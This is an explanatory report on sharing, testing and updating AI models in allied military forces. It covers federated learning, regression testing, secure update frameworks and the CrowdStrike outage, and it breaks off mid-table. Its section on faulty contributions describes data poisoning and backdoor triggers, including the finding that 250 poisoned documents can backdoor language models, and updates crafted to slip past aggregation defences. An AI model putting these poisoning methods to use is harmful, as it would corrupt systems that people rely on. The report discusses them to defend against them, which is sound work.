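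A shared model's abilities can also reveal what data its contributors hold. If the joint detector recognises a new missile launcher under camouflage netting in infrared, the allies can infer that one of them has infrared images of it. Hiding this would mean treating a country's entire contribution as one record. Removing one country out of three changes an average far more than removing one image out of 10,000, so the noise needed to hide a country's contribution would also hide most of what the coalition hoped to learn.

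### Faulty and poisoned contributions

A partner can also damage the joint model, by accident or on purpose. Verma and colleagues propose accepting a partner's data or model only if it is accurate and useful. For data, their simplest test is whether it increases the number of correct, non-duplicate examples.

That test can let in a lot of bad data. Suppose the brigade's country has 10,000 images, 9,800 of them correctly labeled, and an ally offers 500 more, only 100 of them correctly labeled. The number of correct examples rises to 9,900, so under the test the country should accept the images, but the share of wrong labels rises from 2% to almost 6%. Verma and colleagues say that their rule holds only when errors are rare. The rule also treats errors as random, but an enemy who has infiltrated a partner's laboratory would choose them carefully.

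A *backdoor* is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. An attacker could add images of tanks with a small orange panel on the roof, labelled "ambulance", to a detector's training data. The detector would do well on ordinary tests but miss any tank that carried the panel. Planting a backdoor may take very little data. In October 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 poisoned documents were enough to make language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. More harmful behaviour might need more documents.

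In federated learning, an attacker can also send an exaggerated update. If two countries report changes of +0.10 and +0.12 for a weight and the third sends +5.00, the plain average is 1.74. The server could cap the size of each update or take the median, which is 0.12. But if only one ally has images from the Arctic, its update may also be unusual, and the median may discard what the others most need to learn. An attacker can also insert a subtle backdoor through updates that stay within the normal range.

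Small coalitions also have less protection. Krum, a well-known defence that picks the update closest to its neighbours, needs at least five participants to guard against one attacker. Valadi and colleagues cite research in which several poisoning attacks did much less damage in realistic conditions than in earlier experiments. However, one hostile partner in a coalition of three is a far larger share of the participants than one phone among thousands.

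Secure aggregation makes poisoning harder to prevent, because a server that can't see individual updates can't easily reject a bad one. Allies that mainly fear poisoning might do better to let a server they all trust inspect each update. Each ally should still test the joint model on its own images before using it, although this won't reveal a backdoor unless the images contain the trigger. A valid digital signature won't reveal one either, because it only shows who sent the file.

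### From a research alliance to the AUKUS trials

From 2016 to 2021, Britain and the United States funded research on these problems through DAIS ITA, an alliance on distributed analytics. Its planned budget was $8 million to $10 million a year, according to Defense One's *ARL, UK collaboration* (2016). The alliance produced the work of Verma and colleagues. One open question at the time, described by Pearson, Jolley and Evans (2018) in *A Systems Approach to Achieving the Benefits of Artificial Intelligence*, was how AI could learn across partners who trust one another to different degrees, while leaving Britain able to operate alone. DAIS ITA reports 494 publications and some early-stage demonstrators, and says some of the work was moving into civil and military development programmes.

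The best-known trial took place on Salisbury Plain in England in April 2023, under AUKUS, the security partnership of Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Drones from different countries searched for tanks and other ground vehicles. The UK Ministry of Defence's *World first as UK hosts inaugural AUKUS AI and autonomy trial* (2023) reports that teams retrained models while the drones were in flight, added new targets, and exchanged models between the three nations. The Australian Department of Defence (2023) adds that the retraining happened "at the edge". Neither account specifies whether the retraining ran on computers on the drones or on the ground, or gives the models' accuracy before and after it.

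The trial is also not evidence that allies can train models together while keeping their data separate. The UK Ministry of Defence described sharing AI "and the underpinning data to enable it", and didn't mention federated learning. Later work has also involved sharing data. The UK government's *AUKUS takes another step forward with real-time AI trials* says that in a 2024 trial in the United States, a joint team retrained models and put them on drones from each nation. A Pentagon official, Kimberly Sablon, told the Australian Department of Defence (2024) that the coalition was stronger because it no longer trained its systems only on American operational data. In another experiment, on Salisbury Plain in March 2026, each nation's drones sent information to a national server, which passed it to the other two nations. The British Army's *Strength in swarms* (2026) says the three countries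 also shared AI training data there.

The AUKUS partners have gone furthest with software for hunting submarines. Their P-8 patrol aircraft drop *sonobuoys*, floating sensors that listen for submarines, and a jointly developed algorithm can process data from all three countries' buoys. Breaking Defense (2024) reports that even close allies treat this data as highly sensitive, because it reveals what a country can detect, where its buoys are and what it is tracking. The three countries seem to have relied mainly on trust to deal with this, which a looser coalition could not copy.

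The algorithm was due to enter service in 2024. *AI takes flight on Talisman Sabre* (Australian Department of Defence, 2025) describes its first use on an Australian P-8A, during an exercise in mid-2025, where an officer called the AI "a helper, not a decider". Britain had helped to build the model, but a year later its own aircraft were not yet using it. In June 2026 the defence minister Luke Pollard told Parliament that the Royal Air Force planned to fly the algorithms "in the future" and was meanwhile receiving data and insights from its partners' use of them (Pollard, *Boeing P-8*, 2026).

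*Making AUKUS Pillar 2 deliver* (2026), from the Australian think tank ASPI, warns that successful experiments don't by themselves put equipment in users' hands. It proposes judging the programme by how well it meets agreed military needs and how long it takes to reach first use, instead of by the number of demonstrations. The public accounts of the AUKUS AI trials don't yet give enough information to judge the retrained models on either measure.

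### Scaleout and the Swedish Air Force

The Swedish Air Force may have used federated learning, but nearly all the public detail comes from the supplier, Scaleout. TechRadar mentions in one line that Scaleout has worked with the Air Force. The Air Force does not appear to have published its own account, so it isn't clear whether it trained a model, ran a trial or uses the product.

Independent records confirm only that public bodies have backed Scaleout. Uppsala University's *Uppsala innovation in cyber security to help NATO* (2025) reports that in February 2025 NATO's innovation accelerator, DIANA, selected Scaleout's federated learning project for aerial reconnaissance. Swedish innovation agency Vinnova's *Validating a System Development Kit for edge federated learning* records a grant of 4.9 million kronor (roughly half a million US dollars) to study how well federated learning systems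 scale and how secure they are.

Scaleout's founder described the company's method to TechRadar. Software picks out the drone images most likely to improve the model, such as those with uncertain detections, and a person labels them. The site then trains the model locally, tests it against a benchmark, and can run the new version alongside the current one until an operator approves it. If policy and the link allow, sites exchange "protected" updates instead of footage. The founder did not say whether that protection includes secure aggregation or differential privacy, and gave no figures for accuracy or leakage.

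He was also wary of retraining models in flight, which the AUKUS partners had celebrated in 2023. He said that small drones normally run a model in flight and that a computer on the ground retrains it, because uncontrolled retraining mid-mission makes it hard to assure that the model is safe.

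## Testing whether a new version is safe to use

For testing purposes, any change to a system's configuration creates a *new version*, even if the weights stay the same. If a technician rewrites one line of the agent's instructions, the brigade has a new version and should test it.

Small changes can have large effects. *Sufficient Context* found that giving Google's Gemma model incomplete documents was enough to sharply raise its error rate, so adding a folder of half-relevant reports to the agent's search index might do as much damage as installing a badly trained model.

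The way servers run a model matters too. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that worsened answers from its Claude models in August and September 2025. None of them involved new weights:

- From 5 August, some requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs. At first this affected 0.8% of requests to one model, Sonnet 4. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread work among servers, and two days later the share reached 16% in the worst hour.
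- On 25 August, engineers installed a faulty setting that occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.
- In late August, new code for choosing each next word exposed a hidden fault in other software, which sometimes discarded the most likely word. An older workaround had been masking this fault, and engineers had removed it because they thought they had solved the underlying problem.

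Anthropic had run benchmarks and tried changes on small groups of users first. These checks missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Users complained, but their reports seemed contradictory because each fault affected different platforms at different rates. The company also had no clear way to connect the complaints to particular changes. It began to install a fix for the first fault on 4 September, 30 days after the fault appeared.

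A brigade has far fewer users and engineers, so it would probably take longer to find such a fault. It can make the search easier by giving every complete configuration its own identifier, such as a *hash*, a short code that changes if any of the files change.

### When a better average hides harm

Suppose testers run versions 7 and 8 of the brigade's detector on the same 100 images. Version 7 gets 90 right and version 8 gets 93.

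| | Version 8 right | Version 8 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Version 7 right | 88 | 2 |
| Version 7 wrong | 5 | 5 |

Version 8 corrects five of the old mistakes and makes two new ones. Each new mistake is a *negative flip*, a case that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) defines the negative flip rate as the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version gets wrong. The old version got 90 cases right, so the rate here is 2 ÷ 90, or 2.2%.

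Whether version 8 is an improvement depends on what is in the images that the two versions label differently. If version 8 correctly labels five trucks that version 7 called cars, but labels two ambulances as troop carriers, most commanders would rather keep version 7.

Language models have the same problem. *MUSCLE* (2024) found negative flip rates above 60% in the worst cases, and more flips when the new version was only slightly better overall. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked two versions of Meta's small Llama model 2,000 exam questions, repeating each question ten times. The newer version's average score was 1.6 percentage points higher, but it was reliably better on only 11.0% of the questions and reliably worse on 10.3%. It improved in economics, law and psychology but did worse in physics, so the higher average would have misled someone choosing a model for physics.

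Asking each question only once missed 42% of the reliable changes, and a quarter of the changes it found were noise. Cacioli estimates that three runs per question would be enough for a fairly reliable comparison.

If software could predict negative flips, which are cases the old version gets right and the new version gets wrong, it could send those cases to the old version. Sheng and Lu tested several warning signs on six updates of small language models, including the new version's confidence and how far its outputs had moved from the old version's. No single sign was always the best. On one set of multiple-choice questions, the new version's low confidence predicted negative flips well among questions the old version was known to have answered correctly, scoring 0.82 to 0.85 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. Across all the questions, it scored only 0.59 to 0.63. The lower scores are more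 relevant to a unit in the field, because it doesn't know which of the old version's answers were right.

Sheng and Lu also sent the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model. This repaired some negative flips but lost some of the new model's correct answers. Of the three cases they highlight, only one showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 percentage points. Larger models may behave differently, but for now a person has to look at the cases where the versions disagree.

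### Users who have learned the old version's mistakes

People who work with a system for months learn where it fails, and an update can make that knowledge wrong. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) describe the classic experiment on this in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*. They paid online workers to decide whether objects were defective, with help from an AI called Marvin that was right 80% of the time. Accepting Marvin's answer earned a worker 4 cents if it was right and cost 16 cents if it was wrong. Workers could instead get the correct answer another way, but they then earned nothing for that object.

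Accepting every answer earned nothing on average, since 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0. To make money, workers had to learn which objects Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares.

Halfway through the 150 objects, some workers received a version of Marvin that was 85% accurate. Their results improved if it made no new kinds of error. Workers whose version did make new kinds of error did worse than those who had received no update, even though their Marvin was more accurate. Their results stabilised again once they had learned the new pattern of errors.

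The researchers also measured *compatibility*, the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version keeps (88 ÷ 90, or 97.8%, for the brigade's detector). When they retrained a simple model for predicting hospital deaths on 5,000 records instead of 200, it became more accurate overall but kept only 40% of the old version's correct answers. Adding a penalty for new errors during training raised compatibility, at first with little loss of accuracy. A buyer could ask a supplier to add such a penalty.

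Marvin's users learned after every object whether they had been right. Military analysts often don't get that feedback, so they may take much longer to adjust to an update. Later research suggests that they might not even notice it. Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2025), in *What Lies Beneath?*, had 252 people match American Civil War portraits using a face-recognition system that sometimes switched between a 2017 model and a 2021 model. The old model returned 378 possible matches on average and the new one 20. But when the researchers asked whether the model had changed since the previous photo, people were right only 48.9% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. The portrait usually changed too, which may have disguised the switch.

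People may also be slow to revise their trust. In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) analysed 7,200 rounds in which 240 people saw whether an AI had been right and then estimated how accurate it would be in future. In 67.3% of the rounds, the estimate didn't change. The study didn't look at updates to the AI, and some people may have changed their minds by too little to report. But the result fits earlier research, cited in *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), that found people often keep trusting a system after an update has made it worse.

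The same paper cites evidence that even a simple notice of an update can help repair trust after a failure. A useful notice for the brigade would give the version number and also describe the new mistakes, such as "Version 8 sometimes labels ambulances as troop carriers", so that analysts know what to check.

### How many cases a test needs

Suppose version 7 is 90% accurate and testers want to know whether version 8 has fallen to 85%. If each version gets its own random set of cases, the number needed for each is approximately:

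n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two versions' accuracies. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% *significance level*, meaning that if the versions were equally accurate, the test would wrongly show a difference 5% of the time. The 0.84 sets the *power* at 80%, meaning the test would detect a real fall to 85% four times out of five. The result is 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1275) ÷ 0.0025, or about 680 cases per version.

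| Fall the test should detect | Cases per version |
|---|---|
| 90% to 88% | 3,800 |
| 90% to 85% | 680 |
| 90% to 80% | 200 |
| 90% to 70% | 60 |

These must be separate cases. If 680 video frames all show the same parked truck, they are closer to one case than to 680.

Running both versions on the same cases usually reduces the number of cases needed, because only those on which the versions differ help to show which is better. If the detectors differ on 7% of images, about 220 images would be enough to detect the five-point fall. The test needs more cases when the versions differ more often. Cacioli's two Llama versions differed on 16% of questions in a single run, and at that rate the test would need about 520 cases.

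The earlier test of 100 images looks weak by this standard. Version 8 corrected five errors and introduced two, but seven tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly 45% of the time. The brigade therefore can't conclude that version 8 is more accurate on average, although it knows that version 8 got two ambulances wrong.

A unit with only 50 cases can conclude even less about the average. If version 8 gets 45 right, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 96%. If the unit tests each version on a different set of 50 cases, it would detect a fall from 90% to 85% only about 12% of the time, and it could reliably detect only a fall to about 68% or lower. If it runs both versions on the same 50 cases, at least six results must change, all in the same direction, to reach the usual 5% significance level.

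Fifty cases can still be enough to reject an update, but passing the same test is much weaker evidence that the update is safe. If version 8 labels a clearly marked ambulance as a troop carrier, the unit has a good reason to hold the update back, whatever its average score. If version 8 labels 50 ambulances correctly, its true error rate on ambulances could still be as high as 6%. If the true rate is 2%, a test of 50 has a 36% chance of showing no errors.

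It probably makes sense for a central team to run the large test and for each unit to use its 50 cases to look for gross failures on its own cameras, terrain and computers. Several units could also combine their results, but the average might hide a failure that affects only one of them.

### Reviewing an update in hours

In a crisis, the brigade might have an afternoon to decide whether to use an update. It can use three kinds of test, each of which finds faults that the others miss.

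The quickest test usually uses a *replay set*, a fixed collection of past inputs with confirmed answers, which testers run through every new version. It should contain far more ambulances, smoke and decoys than the brigade normally sees, because a random sample would include too few of them. Testers have to keep the set away from the people who train the model, or the new version may have learned the answers.

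Testing a detector on 700 images takes about 12 minutes at one image a second. Testing a new version of the agent takes ten hours, assuming 100 questions, three runs per question and two minutes per answer, a typical speed for a laptop. The brigade can halve that time by using two laptops. It can also save the answers from version 7 so that it doesn't have to run the old version again. Somebody also has to grade the summaries.

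*Silent running* means giving the new version the same live data as the old one without showing its results to the people making decisions. This tests the new version in current weather and against the current enemy, which a replay set can't do. The staff don't yet know the right answers, so they concentrate on cases where the two versions disagree. If two versions of an image detector process 1,000 images a day and disagree on 7%, an analyst who spends 30 seconds on each disagreement will finish the day's review in 35 minutes. The analyst won't find the images that both versions got wrong, so a few of the agreements are worth checking too.

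Silent running needs enough memory and power for two models, which a small edge node may not have. It is also harder with an agent. The silent copy mustn't send messages or edit records, so the brigade can't fully test what would happen if it did.

The third option is a *limited release*, in which one team uses the new version for real work while everyone else keeps the old one. Unlike the other two options, it shows how people react to the new version, including whether they trust it too much. But a small group can miss a rare fault. If a fault affects 0.8% of requests, as Anthropic's first fault initially did, a team that makes 100 requests has a 45% chance of never encountering it. A limited release can also be the first stage of rolling out an update to a larger force.

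If the brigade has only four hours, it could spend the first on the detector's replay set, run version 8 silently for the next two, and use the last to review the cases where the two versions disagree. This test is too short to detect a small fall in accuracy, but it might well reveal the problem with the ambulances. While the brigade waits, version 7 keeps making the mistakes that version 8 would fix. If one of those mistakes is already endangering people, it could be reasonable to install version 8 after the replay alone.

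Testing also has to continue after the update, and for that the brigade needs good logs. For each recommendation, the log should record:

- the identifier of the complete configuration
- the input, or a link to a stored copy
- any documents the agent retrieved
- the output and its confidence score
- whether the user accepted, changed or rejected it

With these records, an investigator can sort complaints by version and see whether they began with a particular change, which Anthropic found difficult. The investigator can also run the same input through the versions before and after the change. A language model may answer differently on a rerun, so the log should store the original answer and the random seed, the number that starts the model's sequence of random choices.

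Logs are of little use if investigators aren't allowed to read them. Anthropic's privacy controls limited its engineers' access to users' conversations, which protected users but slowed the search for the faults. A coalition could face the same problem if an ally flags a bad summary and the engineers who built the agent aren't cleared to see the reports it summarized. The brigade could prepare by keeping a small set of releasable test cases that its allies can run too.

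### British and American rules on changes

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), also known as JSP 936, gives fairly detailed rules for changes to AI systems after deployment. It covers decision-support tools and image recognition as well as weapons. Teams that update a system must test its existing behaviour as well as its new behaviour, to check that it can still do what it could before. Users must take part in testing software updates and retrained systems.

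The directive also covers changes to the system around the model. If a team moves a model to different hardware, it must analyse how the new system differs from the one it tested the model on. After a substantial change to the host system, such as a new processor or operating system, it must show that the AI still performs satisfactorily. All data that influences the output must be under configuration control, which would include the agent's search index. These rules might have led a team to test for faults like Anthropic's, but a standard benchmark could still have missed them.

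Once a system is in use, staff must monitor its performance and its surroundings. If the system behaves outside acceptable limits, they must take it out of use until the appropriate authority has reviewed it. The directive also recommends, but doesn't require, that a subject expert check outputs that support important or risky decisions.

The UK Ministry of Defence leaves each project to decide how many cases to test and how often to monitor. It also accepts that some AI systems can't meet every requirement, and the team must then assess and manage the added risk. A cover note to the ministry's directive calls it in many respects an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools don't exist yet. So a British unit can't assume that a system in service has passed all these tests.

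The Military Aviation Authority's *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025) is narrower and more cautious. This notice from Britain's military aviation regulator offers guidance on safety-related systems, such as those that affect an aircraft's flight path. It recommends that early machine-learning models in aircraft stay fixed while in use, and warns that systems that adapt in operation would be hard to certify. For changes to military air traffic equipment that contains AI, the applicant should submit a review item and agree with the regulator how to assure it. The notice says that testing every foreseeable condition is infeasible. If a system can't fully comply, its operators should keep looking for evidence that it is unsafe.

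A fixed model is easier to test because the version in use is still the one that passed. But fixed models also need monitoring, because the conditions they operate in change. A detector that is never trained on a new enemy vehicle will get worse even if nobody alters it.

American rules were less settled in 2026. The current Directive 3000.09, which covers only weapon systems, requires regression testing when a system changes. However, *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) points out that the directive doesn't define which model updates are "substantial" enough to need revalidation, or how often developers should re-evaluate models that keep learning. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) proposes that each US defence AI system have a plan for maintaining assurance throughout its use, but this is not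 policy.

The defence department also has fewer independent testers. In May 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the Pentagon's operational testing office to cut its staff by about half. The department aims to deploy new commercial models within 30 days of their public release. That could be enough time for a replay set and a week or two of silent running, provided someone has already collected the cases and confirmed the answers.

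## Delivering updates over weak and broken links

A tested update still has to reach the units that need it. The brigade's link carries 2 megabits (0.25 megabytes) a second. A 40-gigabyte language model (20 billion weights at two bytes each) would take about 44 hours to send if the link carried nothing else, and more than a week if the staff could spare only a quarter of the link. A 200-megabyte file would take about 13 minutes over the whole link and under an hour over a quarter of it.

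### Sending less, or sending a courier

An *adapter* is a small set of weights added to a model, like the one allies could exchange in federated learning. A language model keeps most of its weights in large tables. Each might measure 4,096 by 4,096 and hold almost 17 million numbers. A common method instead trains two thin tables, of 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096, and adds their product to the original table. Together the thin tables hold about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% of the full table.

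An adapter works properly only with the base model it was trained on. If the brigade has a different base model, the software may reject the adapter. Worse, if the tables happen to be the right size, the software may load the adapter and produce poor answers without any error message.

A *binary difference* lists only the bytes that differ between the old file and the new one. It suits ordinary software, where a new version may change only a few functions. Retraining a model can change most of its weights slightly, so the difference may be almost as large as the model. The node must also hold the exact old file from which the difference was made. *A Manifest Information Model for Firmware Updates in Internet of Things* (Moran, Tschofenig and Birkholz) therefore lets an update list the versions it applies to. If the brigade's nodes run versions 5, 6 and 7, headquarters has to prepare three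 differences to bring them to version 8, or send the oldest nodes three updates in a row.

*Resumable transfer* splits a file into blocks and continues from the last complete block after a break. Suppose the link breaks at random, on average once every six hours. A 44-hour download has about a 1 in 1,600 chance of running without a break, so one that restarted from the beginning each time would probably never finish. With blocks of 10 megabytes, a break means repeating at most 40 seconds of the download. The file on the server must stay the same until the download finishes, even if headquarters publishes version 9 before then.

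Hand delivery is often faster. A courier who drives 40 gigabytes to the brigade in six hours averages 15 megabits a second, more than seven times the speed of the link.

| Method | Data | Time | What the node must already have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete model by link | 40 GB | 44 hours | Compatible software and free disk space |
| Adapter by link | 200 MB | 13 minutes | The exact base model |
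| Binary difference by link | Up to about 40 GB | Up to about 44 hours | The exact old file |
| Complete model by courier | 40 GB | 6 hours | The same as for a complete model by link |

### A secure update, step by step

The brigade also has to know that an update is genuine and current. One signature from headquarters isn't enough, because signatures on old versions remain valid and an enemy who stole the key could sign anything. The Update Framework (TUF) specification addresses both problems. Work on it began in 2009, after researchers found security flaws in all the popular Linux package managers, the programs that install software.

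TUF divides signing authority among four roles. Each role can have a *threshold*, the number of different keys that must sign before a node accepts a file. The thresholds below are examples from Uptane, a related standard for vehicles.

| Role | What it signs | Signatures needed |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of keys that each role may use | 5 of 8 |
| Targets | The hash and size of each approved file | 3 of 4 |
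| Snapshot | The current version number of each targets list | 1 of 2 |
| Timestamp | A statement of which snapshot is the newest | 1 of 2 |

With a threshold of five out of eight, an enemy would have to steal five root keys to forge a signature, and headquarters could lose three and still sign. The root and targets keys stay offline, for example in a safe. The timestamp key is usually on a connected server, which signs a fresh statement every day or so. An enemy who breaks into that server can't use the timestamp key to approve a model.

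The signed lists are called *metadata*, and each carries a version number and an expiry date. An update to version 8 of the brigade's detector works as follows:

1. The node records the time and uses it for every expiry check in this update. Metadata that expire after a day therefore don't interrupt a 44-hour download.
2. The node fetches any new root lists in order. Each needs enough signatures under both the old list of keys and the new one.
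3. It fetches the timestamp statement and rejects it if the signature is wrong, the date has passed or the version number is lower than before.
4. It fetches the snapshot, makes the same checks, and confirms that this is the snapshot named in the timestamp statement.
5. It fetches the targets list, checks it against the snapshot, and reads the hash and size of version 8.
6. It downloads version 8 and compares the hash. Only then does the installer get the file.

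The expiry dates limit a *freeze attack*, in which an enemy who controls a relay station keeps sending the node the same old metadata. Every signature is genuine, but the node gets no notice of version 8. If the metadata expire after a day, the node will detect the problem within a day and can warn the staff, though it still can't get the update.

The version numbers stop a *rollback attack*, in which the enemy sends an older, weaker version. Suppose version 6 misses tanks under a certain kind of netting, and the enemy has a signed copy. If the node has already accepted snapshot 41, it will reject the version 6 metadata, which date from snapshot 35. Headquarters can still return the brigade to an older version by issuing new metadata with a higher number.

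A node can compare an update only with versions it has a record of. An early draft by Moran describes an attack that uses an old but valid update against a device that has been offline for a long time. If the brigade's node has version 5 and no record of version 8, the flawed version 6 appears newer, and only its expiry date can stop the node from installing it.

### When an expiry date blocks a good update

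An outage doesn't by itself prevent later updates. When the link returns, the node can fetch fresh metadata, and TUF lets it start from a root list that has expired. Expiry becomes a problem when an update reaches a node that is still cut off. Uptane suggests that metadata showing whether new software is available should expire quickly, for example after a day. If a courier has to drive around a destroyed bridge and arrives after 30 hours, that metadata will have expired and the node will refuse a good update.

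Headquarters could extend the expiry period to 14 days. The courier would then arrive before expiry, but an enemy could keep a node frozen on old software for up to 14 days instead of one, and could use a captured drive for just as long. Even 14 days may be too short for some equipment. Campbell gives typical disconnections of minutes to hours for drone swarms, hours to days for maritime patrols, and days to weeks for ground sensors.

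Expiry dates also mean that headquarters has to keep renewing the metadata. HERE's *Manage metadata expiry dates*, a guide to a commercial update service, gives default expiry periods of 31 days for the targets list and 365 days for the root list. If nobody renews them in time, the service can't send updates to anyone.

A node also needs an accurate clock to apply an expiry date, and a brigade could lose hours to a clock fault. In *Offline lockbox failing*, a thread on computer maker Toradex's support forum, a customer describes a device that rejected updates from a USB drive because the root metadata had "expired". The customer created new update bundles, changed software versions and reinstalled the system. The metadata were valid, but the device's clock was wrong, probably because the reinstallation had reset it.

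Uptane warns that a slow clock is dangerous too, because it lets an attacker reuse old metadata. It also advises against using GPS as a secure source of time, because civilian signals are commonly spoofed.

### How Uptane and SUIT deal with cut-off devices

Uptane normally needs a two-way connection. The vehicle reports what it has installed, and a server called the director sends back instructions on what to install next. The vehicle then checks these instructions against a second source, the image repository, whose main signing keys are kept offline. An enemy who takes over only the director therefore can't get an unapproved file installed on a vehicle that runs the full checks.

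In *Offline Updates*, Oster and Wise (2021) add a separate signing role, with its own expiry dates, for devices without a connection. They suggest an expiry period of about two weeks for technicians who regularly download new bundles, and perhaps a year or more for drives sent directly to customers. The ordinary online metadata can still expire after a day.

Oster and Wise's design can't withdraw a bundle from a device that receives no new metadata. Suppose a courier leaves on Monday with version 8, and headquarters withdraws it on Tuesday after finding that it labels ambulances as troop carriers. On Wednesday the brigade's node will still accept version 8, because the signatures are genuine and the expiry date hasn't passed. Oster and Wise acknowledge that such a device won't receive notice of the withdrawal until it goes online or gets newer metadata on another drive. They advise caution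 about when devices accept offline updates at all.

SUIT (Software Updates for Internet of Things) is a project of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards. Each SUIT update has a *manifest*, a signed description of the file, the devices it is meant for and the steps for installing it. Moran and colleagues require manifest formats to include a sequence number, which protects against rollback, but make an expiry date optional. They recommend using one where the device has a secure source of time. They also suggest showing the expiry date to a user for confirmation, since people usually know what day it is. A staffed headquarters could easily catch a faulty clock this way.

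*Update Management Extensions for Software Updates for Internet of Things (SUIT) Manifests* (Moran and Takayama, 2026) proposes further controls. An update could have a priority and a "use before" date, and could wait for local permission, enough power, a network or a set time. These controls are optional, and a device must reject a manifest containing a command it doesn't support, so headquarters has to know what each node supports before sending it a manifest.

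SUIT leaves more of the decision to whoever runs the devices, which is useful for a force whose devices range from tiny sensors to trucks full of computers. For the brigade's own node, Oster and Wise's separate offline role seems the better model. A bundle valid for 14 days would cover the 72-hour outage and a slow courier, while updates sent over the link would keep the protection of a one-day expiry. The expiry date should apply only to installing new versions, so that the brigade can keep using the version it has.

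### Installing in two slots

If a node loses power while overwriting its old version with a new one, it may be left with no working version. *A Concise Binary Object Representation (CBOR)-based Serialization Format* (Moran, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual remedy, *A/B images*, in which the running version writes the new one to a separate part of the storage.

Suppose version 7 runs from slot A. The node writes version 8 to slot B, checks its hash, and changes the setting that determines which slot it starts from. If the power fails during the write, slot A is untouched. Once the node restarts from slot B, version 8 has perhaps ten minutes to pass a basic check, such as labelling 20 stored images. If it crashes or fails the check, the node goes back to slot A without outside instructions, which is especially valuable to a unit that can't call for help.

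Keeping two 40-gigabyte models mainly requires more storage. They need 80 gigabytes of disk, but not twice the working memory, since only one runs at a time. An automatic check will catch a detector that doesn't start, but it may well pass one that mislabels a few ambulances.

### CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, security software that watches computers for signs of an attack. On 19 July 2024, the company sent a small file to Windows computers running Falcon, and the computers began to crash. The Hacker News (2024) put the number affected in the millions, and Microsoft estimated it at 8.5 million, less than 1% of all Windows machines.

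The file, Channel File 291, was configuration data containing patterns for recognising attacks, with no new program code or AI model. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch that had existed since February. The definition of one type of pattern listed 21 input fields, but Falcon supplied only 20 values. The mismatch did no harm at first because every earlier pattern had a wildcard, meaning "match anything", in the 21st field, so Falcon never needed to read it. One of the new patterns required a specific value there, so Falcon tried to read a 21st value that didn't exist, and Windows crashed.

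Several checks could have found the mismatch:

- When engineers built the software, no tool compared the number of fields in the definition with the number of values supplied.
- All 12 automated test cases used a wildcard in the 21st field.
- The stress test used a pattern designed to match any value.
- The program that validated new files assumed that Falcon would supply 21 values.
- Falcon itself didn't check whether a value existed before trying to read it.

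Earlier files of the same type had worked in real use, which probably made the new one look safe. CrowdStrike did not test each new pattern in the component that would interpret it.

The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but this didn't repair computers that had already crashed. Falcon loads early in Windows startup so that it can catch malware that also starts early. Many computers therefore crashed again at every restart, before they could download the corrected file. Somebody had to start each of them in a special mode and delete the bad file. If the disk was encrypted, that person often needed a recovery key. By 29 July, ten days later, about 99% of the usual number of Windows sensors were back online.

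In a *staged release*, an update goes to a small group of computers first and to larger groups only if nothing goes wrong. CrowdStrike (2024) said that it already released new versions of the Falcon program this way, but it did not do so for pattern files. If it had started with 1% of computers, the fault might have hit about 85,000 machines instead of 8.5 million. The crashes came so quickly that the company would probably have noticed them before sending the file to a second group.

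CrowdStrike has since begun releasing these files in stages, with a waiting period between groups, and lets customers choose when and where to install them. But the last group gets protection against a new attack later than the first. An armed force faces the same trade-off when an update fixes a dangerous mistake. It should still stage changes to thresholds, instructions and reference data, as well as new models, because a small data file was enough to cause the CrowdStrike failure.

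### The same fault in units out of contact

A brigade whose link was down during those 78 minutes would never have received the file. One that received it just before losing its link would have crashed computers and no way to get instructions. Its staff could still repair the computers by hand if they had a recovery drive, printed steps and the keys to their encrypted disks, but not if the only copy of the keys was on a server at home or on another crashed computer. An unattended sensor would stay broken until somebody reached it.

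Two slots would help only if each held the complete configuration. If the slots held different versions of the program but shared one folder of pattern files, the node would go back to the old program, read the same bad file and crash again. Couriers could also spread the bad file after headquarters withdrew it, since their drives would remain valid until the expiry date.

Staged release is harder with disconnected units because it relies on reports from the first group to receive the update. Suppose engineers send an update to 20 nodes, and an hour later 14 have reported success and six are silent. The six may have crashed, or they may have lost their links. The engineers could wait to hear from all 20, but that might take days. They could choose only well-connected nodes for the first group, but those may have newer computers and steadier power than nodes at the front.

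*The Deployment Problem* (2026), a working paper on military software, points out that units tend to receive updates during port calls and other short periods of contact, when they may not learn immediately whether an update works. A ship would therefore do better to install an update on its first day in port, use it for the rest of the stay, and sail with the old version still in the other slot.

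## Pausing updates during a crisis

Suppose version 8 of the brigade's detector is ready to install when the brigade learns that an attack is likely within two days. The commander orders the staff to "freeze the system". The staff could interpret this order in four ways, and each would give the brigade a different system on the day of the attack.

### Four different orders

- *Holding new versions* keeps the brigade on version 7. Engineers elsewhere can go on building and testing version 8.
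- *Stopping learning in use* prevents the system from changing itself, for example by saving notes to its memory.
- *Suspending one function* turns off a single task, such as recommending strikes.
- *Suspending the whole system* sends the staff back to radios and paper maps.

Holding versions and stopping learning are both pauses, because the system goes on running. The table suggests how each order might work.

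| Order | Possible trigger | Who could give it | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
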